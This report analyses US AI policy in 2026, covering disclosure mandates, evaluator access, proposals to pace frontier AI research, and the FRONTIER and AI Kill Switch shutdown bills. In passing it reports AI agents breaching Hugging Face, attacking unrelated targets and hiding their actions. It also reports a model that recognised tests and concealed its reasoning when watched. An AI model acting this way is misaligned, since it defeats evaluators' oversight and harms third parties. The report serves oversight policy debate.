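Mandatory disclosure is the most direct remedy. A law could require developers to file standard reports every few months on their training compute, test scores for unreleased models and the share of research done by AI. Developers would object that rivals could learn from the reports. That objection is strong for training methods but weaker for totals and rates, which show how fast a company is progressing without revealing its methods.

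Kaplan's reply to OpenAI shows why a fixed schedule would help. The reply included pretraining loss curves for successive generations of Claude, a month after Anthropic had removed so much from METR's report. The two decisions may be consistent, since past losses are surely less sensitive than the causes of the current acceleration. But in both cases Anthropic chose what the public could see and when. Under a fixed schedule, legislators would get the figures whether or not they helped a company's argument.

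A second remedy is a legal right of access for independent evaluators, who at present need the developer's invitation. In October, in a separate arrangement, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access much like that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require only narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. These terms are much better than those for the acceleration report. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest of three tiers and needs permission to publish.

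Anthropic compared the arrangement with the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison is generous, because banks cannot choose or dismiss their inspectors, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. Reuters reported that both companies had also sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. A statute could let a public body appoint the evaluators and set the rules on redaction. METR itself has proposed some rules for evaluations, including private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about the limits of its access.

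Security is the best argument against wide access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Every organisation that holds a developer's secrets gives attackers another place to steal them, and a small legislative office would be an attractive target. Evaluators can reduce the risk by reading the data on the company's premises and equipment, as the six METR employees can, and taking away only their conclusions.

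Confidential briefings would be quicker to arrange. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi supports the idea so that members can see METR's full report. A committee could read it in closed session. Members would then know more than the public, but they could not quote the evidence in debate, and experts who disagreed with METR could not respond to it unless the committee admitted them. A briefing by the developer alone would be worse, since the company would select the evidence. A law could help by allowing evaluators to answer a committee's questions in private despite any confidentiality agreement.

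Whistleblower protection covers what the other remedies miss, such as a test that a company ran but never reported. California's SB 53 already includes some protection. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning against self-improving AI, according to press coverage cited in *Who Can Say No?* (2026). A public resignation can draw attention to a danger, but legislators still need the evidence behind it, and an employee who publishes internal documents may break the law or help a competitor. Letting employees give documents to a regulator who must keep them secret would answer most of the trade-secret objection. But employees usually see only part of a company's work, and METR found the evidence ambiguous even after 11 weeks with access to far more of it. Employees' reports would probably be most useful for helping an independent evaluator decide where to look.

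## Conditional slowdown: the advice on pacing AI research

Some of the people who know the developers' internal data best have also advised the government in public. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies released a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. By the next day more than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the total later passed 1,300. The signers warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026), and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing.

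The letter did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The signers also did not specify which research to slow, by how much, on what evidence, or who would decide, so a legislator could learn from the letter that insiders were worried, but not what to put in a bill. This vagueness probably helped the signers gather support. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signers included OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Kaplan, who by December were disagreeing in public about what a limit should measure.

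The employees turned to the government because a company that slows down alone falls behind. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that rivals can use every week of delay to win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain by cooperating, but either does worse if it cooperates alone.

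### An if-then definition of pacing

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that generally favours faster innovation, answered the letter with a report for policymakers. It found reasonable evidence that AI research is becoming more automated. On one open problem in AI safety, for example, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. The institute found much less evidence about how much automation would speed up AI progress. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its newest models were on a faster trend, but as of August Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up. METR later found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, so this part of the advice needed updating within months.

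The institute then proposed defining pacing as an if-then policy. Experts would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving more customers with existing models, building new applications, or studying how to make further automation safer.

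Suppose the threshold is AI systems running a long series of training experiments without human review. A company that reached it could keep using its chips to run existing models for hospitals, and could move some of its researchers to monitoring. The institute thinks AI progress under such a policy might still be much faster than today's. It worries that jumps in hacking ability as large as the one with Anthropic's Claude Mythos could happen every week, or even every day.

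The report asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to propose thresholds after consulting developers, chip companies and outside evaluators, but gives no number itself. The institute does not think automation already justifies slowing down, and it says policy experts have no agreed strategy for a sudden acceleration. A number chosen now might also outlast the reasoning behind it, as the 10^26 threshold has.

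Another reason to agree on conditions first is that people disagree about pacing partly because they make different forecasts. Someone who thinks a dangerous acceleration is impossible gives up little by accepting a rule that takes effect only if one happens. People who expect the acceleration and welcome it won't be persuaded, but many of the others could agree on such a rule.

Much of the value comes from preparing the response beforehand, as with the trigger points in the Thames plan. CAISI's guidelines would cover how companies could move people and chips to other work without going out of business. But deferring the threshold is risky, because if AI research speeds up before CAISI finishes its analysis, the government will have a definition of pacing but no threshold for triggering it.

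### Recommendations for different forecasts

The institute's 23 recommendations are meant to be worth adopting even if full automation never arrives. Each should target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and have minor downsides or clear benefits whatever happens. It also should not penalise cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator that someone could easily misuse.

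| Area | Recommendations | An example | Possible use without full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Companies publish how much research they delegate to AI | Outsiders can follow AI progress better |
| Government capacity | 3 | CAISI gets at least $84 million a year | Officials can test models for other dangers |
| Risk management | 1 | CAISI drafts thresholds and responses | Practice in planning for a crisis |
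| Verification | 6 | Industry builds a data centre whose operator can prove how it uses its chips | Companies can check each other's promises on other subjects, such as biological data |
| Resilience | 2 | The government spends $80 million a year on early warning of new pathogens | Helps against natural epidemics |
| American lead over China | 7 | Congress tightens controls on chipmaking equipment | Slows a rival, for those who want that |
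| International cooperation | 2 | The United States and China draft joint guidelines | Keeps a channel open for other AI risks |

A little arithmetic shows how people with different forecasts could support the same measure. Suppose it costs *C*, brings a side benefit *S* in any case, and has a probability *p* of preventing a loss *L*. It is worth adopting if

*pL* + *S* > *C*.

If the side benefit alone covers the cost, the spending is worthwhile whatever the forecast. Even without a side benefit, CAISI's $84 million would be worth spending to prevent a $10 billion loss (an invented figure) if *p* were above 0.84% a year. A legislator who puts *p* at 1% and one who puts it at 50% could therefore both vote for the spending.

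The seven recommendations on China are harder to justify in this way because they depend on a particular view of China, though they may not depend on a particular forecast about AI. A legislator who thinks tighter export controls would make Beijing less willing to cooperate could reasonably see the controls as working against the two recommendations on international cooperation.

Several recommendations would supply some of the evidence needed for a threshold. The first is for companies to publish figures such as the gap between their internal and public models, how often humans review work delegated to AI, and how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI. The second is for Congress to require disclosure of risk management, incidents and the principles companies train their models to follow. This would fill a gap because, according to the institute, neither California's SB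 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face breach. The third would let CAISI place its staff inside the companies, and the fifth would improve intelligence on Chinese developers.

The first recommendation is weak because the institute wants to keep it voluntary. A threshold for automated research needs these figures, and the redactions in METR's report show that a company may withhold information when it can choose. If commercial worries about disclosure are manageable, as the institute argues, they are not much of a reason to avoid a legal duty, at least for totals and rates. CAISI staff inside the companies could see the same figures, but Congress would have to fund the staff and companies would have to admit them.

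International agreements would also need evidence about what other countries' data centres are doing. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technology for checking this. The institute proposes a contest in which teams run small computing clusters, make mock agreements with each other and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching a cheat. Without better technology, it warns, governments might be able to enforce an agreement only through large-scale inspections or by shutting down data centres, which would turn pacing into a pause.

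The institute acts mostly as a broker on whether to slow AI down. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary by the report's own researchers, that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. The report presents evidence on each side, identifies open questions, and aims to leave Congress with more choices later. The institute is openly an advocate on preparation. It recommends one package, names bills to pass and opposes bans on new data centres, without comparing rival packages or showing what a legislator who wanted a pause now would choose. The definition of pacing is also less neutral than it looks, because moving resources to applications is a particular policy that appeals to people who want AI to spread quickly. The advice is still useful, provided a committee also hears from people who would define pacing differently.

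### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommends a more definite course. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, since the summer, AI had been helping to build its successors so effectively that progress might become too fast to control. Second, the agents in the Hugging Face breach had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

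Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive and cheat, and he thinks an extra year or two to learn how to prevent this could greatly reduce the risk. His plan was to put outside evaluators inside every frontier company, have companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

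In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation:

- companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally
- government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block dangerous ones
- independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's
- companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency can lengthen the wait
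- the government blocks models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match

He also wants to let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

The fifth principle is close to the institute's if-then policy, and somebody would still have to choose the thresholds. The waiting period, by contrast, is a number that a drafter could put straight into a bill. It requires only a finding that a new model is significantly more capable than the last, not a forecast of when AI becomes dangerous.

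Anthropic has also put off its next model's pretraining until January on its own initiative, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had put off pretraining by more than a month, and had listed the delay among its business risks.

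A leading AI company has an obvious interest in the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his first proposal. A wait that applies to everyone might also help the leader stay ahead. Amodei can answer that he wants laws and outside evaluators because nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* takes a similar position, leaving decisions about pace to democratic processes. Amodei's answer is a good response to the charge that he wants to set the pace himself, but legislators still need someone other than Anthropic to check whether 60 to 90 days is the right wait.

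### How much time a pause buys

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic delayed one large training run but did not stop its other research.

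Lifland also modelled the waiting periods, as did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The table shows how much later each milestone would arrive if the wait applied throughout the period of rapid automation.

| Wait | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
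| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Gould and Bostock explain that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The later milestones slip by more than the length of a single wait, probably because each new generation has to wait again. Even so, 126 days is far short of the year or two Amodei hopes for. At the same ratio, postponing superintelligence by a year would take a wait of about

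60 × 365 ÷ 126 ≈ 174 days,

or nearly six months for each model. The true figure would probably be higher, since the gain per day of waiting is smaller for the 60-day wait than for the 14-day one.

Legislators should treat these numbers as rough estimates. Lifland's are medians of wide ranges, and both sets come from the same model, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right. They also cover only lost time, not the benefits of a delay. Anthropic says it delayed training to improve security and alignment, and a delay of two or three days could be well worth it if it kept someone from stealing the next model. Still, an estimate like this lets a committee compare a wait with a training delay and ask an advocate of either one how much time it needs to gain.

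### Stopping instead of slowing

Some critics think no delay of this size is enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop, not just slow down. In Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

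The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown can't provide enough time.

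Another practical argument against waiting for a trigger is that tests may not reveal when a model has reached it. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. An if-then policy that relied on those tests might never have taken effect, whereas a ban on large training runs would not depend on them.

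Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes companies can do so, and wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every country. A committee could usefully ask the same question, because the answer would separate the objection about authoritarian states from the objection about lost benefits. Feasibility would remain a problem either way. Because so little verification technology is available, an international pause would need intrusive inspections from the start, and a ban on "superintelligence" would still need a definition that an inspector could apply before anyone had built it.

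Doubts about testing are a good reason to set thresholds well below the level suspected to be dangerous, and to treat inconclusive results as a reason to hold a model back. They are a weaker reason to ban a whole class of research permanently, since tests and monitoring may improve.

### The case against any slowdown

President Trump objects that a slowdown would let China catch up. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Anthropic has made part of this argument itself, writing in a paper on 2028 that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders will shape its rules. If that is right, a slowdown that gave China the lead could be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. The Chinese government described the companies' calls as "fearmongering", which suggests cooperation would be difficult too.

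The best reply is that Chinese developers depend heavily on American progress. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies advanced more slowly, Chinese ones would have less to copy. A slowdown would therefore shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. The Institute for Progress thinks that stricter chip controls and other measures could, in the best case, extend the lead to more than two years. Amodei backs three of the export-control bills that the institute supports, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

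This reply works well for delays of a few months but is less convincing for a complete halt of a year or two. A lead of 13 or 14 months would not outlast such a halt, and the two-year lead depends on policies that Congress has not yet passed. Anyone who recommends a halt that long needs a plan for getting China to stop too.

The other main objection is that delay costs lives. Amodei makes this argument even though he wants to slow down. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Supporters of a pause answer that people could keep using existing models. Rodriguez argues that today's AI could still transform medicine and science, and Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* makes a similar point about economic growth during the AI Futures Project's proposed pause of a couple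 of years. Existing models would reduce the harm from delay but not eliminate it, because some cures may need a model that nobody has built yet, and a longer pause would delay more of those cures.

Trump's opposition also limits what advisers can usefully recommend. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. A strong AI bill might get the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate, but overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted to override, the bill would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin therefore suggests starting with measures that both parties already support, such as protecting models from theft and strengthening export controls. Whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports might also get enough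 votes. Most of these are among the institute's preparatory measures, so a Congress that cannot agree on a slowdown could still collect some of the evidence it would need to decide on one.

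## Shutdown bills and expert briefings in Congress, 2026

On 23 July 2026, five days before AI company employees published their letter on pacing, House members introduced two bills that would let the government shut down a frontier model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would also set rules on disclosure and audits. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which is about a fifth as long.

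### Two ways to stop a model

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the power to the Secretary of Commerce, while the House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must advise the Secretary | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who has no veto | The Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
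| Required finding | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" has happened |
| What the order can stop | Development, release and internal use, wholly or in part | Running the model and access to it. The bill does not mention training |
| Duration | 45 days at first, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No stated limit |
| First appeal | A hearing at the Commerce Department, with a decision within 30 days of the request | A petition within 48 hours, with a decision within five days |
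| Court review | A district court, after a final order | An appeals court, on a petition within 60 days |
| Highest fine for disobeying | $10 million per violation per day, with prison for wilful violations | $20 million a day |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can act before anyone is hurt, but has to predict a disaster with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to wait for an incident, but ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage would be enough. An incident would also qualify, even if nobody is harmed, if a model resists a lawful shutdown, hides a capability or intention from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal its developer did not intend.

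The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how much the wording matters. The agents tried to hide what they had done, which seems to meet the Kill Switch Act's definition. But the bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents had started in a test environment, so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control within 72 hours. The Commerce Secretary could have stopped the model only after finding that it might soon cause something far worse.

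Both findings require technical judgements that researchers still dispute. For example, there is no accepted test for a model's intentions. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to apply any relevant methods the Secretary has published and to attach the resulting assessment to the finding. But it does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, and the initial 45-day order needs no assessment.

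A developer may wait a long time to reach a court. If it requests a hearing on the tenth day after receiving an order, which is the deadline, the Secretary has until day 40 to decide, and the order expires on day 45. If the Secretary issues a final order before then, the developer can go to court, but the model stays suspended unless the judge intervenes. If the Secretary lets the order expire, courts can review it only on constitutional grounds. This gives one official a lot of power based on a preliminary judgement, but it is hard to see how an emergency order could work if every developer could block it immediately.

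The FRONTIER Act requires each suspension order to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets them or the danger passes. The Kill Switch Act has no such rule, but it does require companies to build in advance the means of shutting a model down, and officials to check afterwards that the companies have obeyed.

Congress could not simply pass both bills as written. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could create an exception only by explicitly referring to that procedure. The bill would therefore limit improvised interventions such as the administration's order that Anthropic suspend access to one of its models.

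### What counts as frontier AI

The FRONTIER Act divides developers into three tiers. The money tests cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model it releases, and report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, register, and report risks from internal use every three months |
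| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The sponsors had published a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. It used revenue to decide which developers had duties, and critics pointed out that a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell could train frontier models without having any duties. The July bill dropped the revenue test from the first tier and added spending to the others. It also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with helping to improve the draft. But the sponsors also removed its protections for whistleblowers, which weakened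 the bill.

The new tiers only partly address the criticism. The second tier requires both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would stay in the first. It would have to publish a report only when it released a model. A company that used its models only for automated AI research could therefore avoid nearly every duty except reporting incidents, although the Secretary could still suspend its work.

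The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. This is odd because the bill directs the Under Secretary to consider more efficient algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 are already below the threshold. The Secretary could not suspend them under this bill, no matter how dangerous they proved, unless they derive from a larger model that is under an order.

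The Kill Switch Act measures compute in money. It covers systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing at market prices, if the company earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. An H100 chip running at 40% of full speed performs about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. If it rents for *P* dollars an hour, $100 million buys

(10^8 ÷ *P*) × 1.44 × 10^18 operations.

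At $2 an hour that is 7.2 × 10^25, and at $7.50 it is 1.9 × 10^25. Both prices are plausible, so officials could change the threshold almost fourfold by choosing between them. The threshold would also rise as computing gets cheaper. But unlike the Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act, CISA would have to update the definitions every year and could make them broader. It could also replace compute cost with a measure of capability, which is close to the flexibility California's working group wanted.

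Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would also decide which security incidents count. But the bill as introduced lists those incidents and directs CISA to update only the definitions of the companies and technology covered.

### Leaving the safety judgement to verifiers

The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on private "independent verification organizations". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's Best* explains that an ordinary auditor checks whether a large developer follows its own safety framework, while a licensed verifier judges whether a very large developer's safety practices are good enough. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

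Under the June draft, the head of CAISI would have licensed these organisations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill gives the job to the new Under Secretary. Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods, and the Under Secretary, advised by expert panels, decides whether they are adequate. The Under Secretary can withdraw a licence if the methods become obsolete. This arrangement could adapt faster than tests set by statute, because a verifier can adopt a new test without waiting for Congress.

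The judgement required of the verifiers is more troubling, because the bill defines acceptable safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier can estimate the chance that someone will use a model to make a weapon, but not how many medical discoveries would justify that risk. Congress would write into law a technical number, 10^26, that goes out of date quickly, yet leave private firms to make a value judgement that voters might expect Congress to make. It could instead set a maximum acceptable risk and let the verifiers check whether a developer stays within it. That would be politically harder, and nobody can yet estimate such risks precisely.

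Developers would also choose and pay their verifiers, so a lenient verifier might win more business. The bill leaves detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary and has the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether the verifiers are independent. The bill also protects verifiers from most lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. This protection may persuade cautious organisations to take the work, but it also removes a reason to be careful.

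Verifiers would have a legal right to the unredacted records they need, which METR did not have at Anthropic. They would have to disclose any important limits on their access, and officials could challenge excessive redactions in the public version. Congress would learn much less than the verifiers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) says that members would receive every emergency order, along with reports on how officials had used the power. But the bill gives them no automatic access to the verifiers' full assessments, and the yearly report on incidents would contain only anonymous, combined information.

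The bill would also override state laws on AI transparency, audits and incident reports, including those of California, New York and Illinois. Developers would get one set of rules, but states could no longer set a better threshold if the federal one became outdated.

### The September warnings

LegiScan's *US HB9925*, a copy of the congressional record from early September, shows the FRONTIER Act still waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon had worked there for four months and gave up his shares. Several current employees publicly agreed with him.

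Coxon warned legislators but did not propose a policy, and they drew different conclusions. Lieu promoted the Kill Switch Act, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI, and Moran called for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". One senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. An insider's warning can evidently put a subject on the agenda without helping members choose among pending bills.

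On 16 September Sanders held a private briefing for members of both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) describes plans for an hour with three speakers and nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers; Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI; and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

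Nearly all the attendees were Democrats, and the only Republican was Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, according to SBS News' *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026). Because the event was a briefing rather than a hearing, nobody testified under oath and there are no minutes, according to HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026). The public therefore knows only what participants told reporters.

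Hinton told the members that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set up safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He called the Hugging Face breach a "little Chernobyl" and said that developers needed to slow down because AI was now designing better AI. Tegmark called for an "FDA for AI" in an interview with Cirrone, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (2026). The FDA, the American drug regulator, makes companies show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. Cotra had studied the breach most closely, but what Cotra told the members is not public.

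These public remarks suggest that the briefers were openly advocating policies. Hinton wanted a slowdown and Tegmark wanted a regulator, but neither is known to have compared the two for the members. A regulator that approves products before sale would not necessarily slow research inside a company. The briefers may have discussed in private where to put a threshold and which of the July bills would have covered the breach, but there is no public sign that they did.

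The briefing seems to have impressed those who attended. Senator Elizabeth Warren said afterwards that there were only a few minutes left to gain meaningful control of AI agents. Kennedy said even a 1% chance of AI endangering humanity deserved serious attention, but that Congress was not ready to attempt a global solution. Both already had reasons to be interested, though, and most of the Republicans whose votes a bill would need had stayed away. Sanders was also about to introduce his own bill, which probably made it easier for opponents to dismiss the event.

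### Open and closed advice

Sanders had tried a more public format in April, when four researchers spoke for about 75 minutes on a livestream from the Capitol. They were Tegmark, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, who joined online from China. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that all four thought prominent warnings about AI were not overstated, including Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction. The livestream let anyone check and reply to what they said, but nobody at the event argued that the danger was small.

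Company leaders have drawn a much larger audience. Over 60 senators attended a closed forum in September 2023 with the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Tesla, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023). Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, reported broad agreement that government should play a part in regulating AI, but this left open what the rules should be.

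An open hearing four months earlier had produced more usable advice. OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license models above some level of capability. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wanted safety reviews before wide release. Together they gave the senators several options, though none of them set out the full range. Two of the three worked for companies with a stake in the outcome, but senators could question them about their differences, and anyone can still read the transcript.

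In a closed session, witnesses can discuss security weaknesses or confidential company data, and members can ask basic questions without embarrassment. The September briefing would still be easier to defend if the speakers had afterwards published a short statement of their evidence and recommendations, leaving out whatever had to stay secret.

### How party leaders responded

House Speaker Mike Johnson said that he supported guardrails but that companies, not Congress, should be responsible for safety. He argued that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States, according to WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Johnson planned a vote on protecting households from the energy costs of data centres, but none on a wider AI bill before the House's six-week recess. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* reports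 that President Trump repeatedly called fears about AI a "HOAX".

Some Republicans disagreed with the president but did not trust the AI companies either. Representative Chip Roy of Texas rejected Trump's view that a strong president is enough to keep AI safe. Roy also asked whether AI executives who called for a slowdown, such as Amodei, might want a monopoly. Legislators who share developers' concerns about safety can therefore still reject their advice.

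Many Democrats spoke of acting in 2027 if they won a majority, which they have since done in both chambers.

### Rival bills and their position in December

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used the September alarm to press for a vote on S. 2938, which they had introduced a year earlier. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the bill would create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. The bill places the programme in the Department of Energy and uses the 10^26 threshold. In a letter to congressional leaders, the senators wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

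| Bill | Judgements Congress makes in the text | Judgements left to an agency | Judgements left to licensed verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The 10^26 threshold, the money tests and the size of a catastrophe | Minimum standards for safety frameworks, any increase in the thresholds, and whether a risk is imminent | How to test the largest developers' safeguards, and whether they are good enough |
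| AI Kill Switch Act | The first cost and revenue thresholds, and the list of incidents | Yearly changes to the companies and systems covered, whether an incident has happened, and how strongly to respond | None |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The 10^26 threshold | How to assess and monitor the systems | None |

Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would also set its own thresholds, within the agency's minimum standards, for deciding when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

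On 23 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented their bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). The severity of that penalty makes the definition of superintelligence important, because a researcher has to know before a training run whether it would be a crime.

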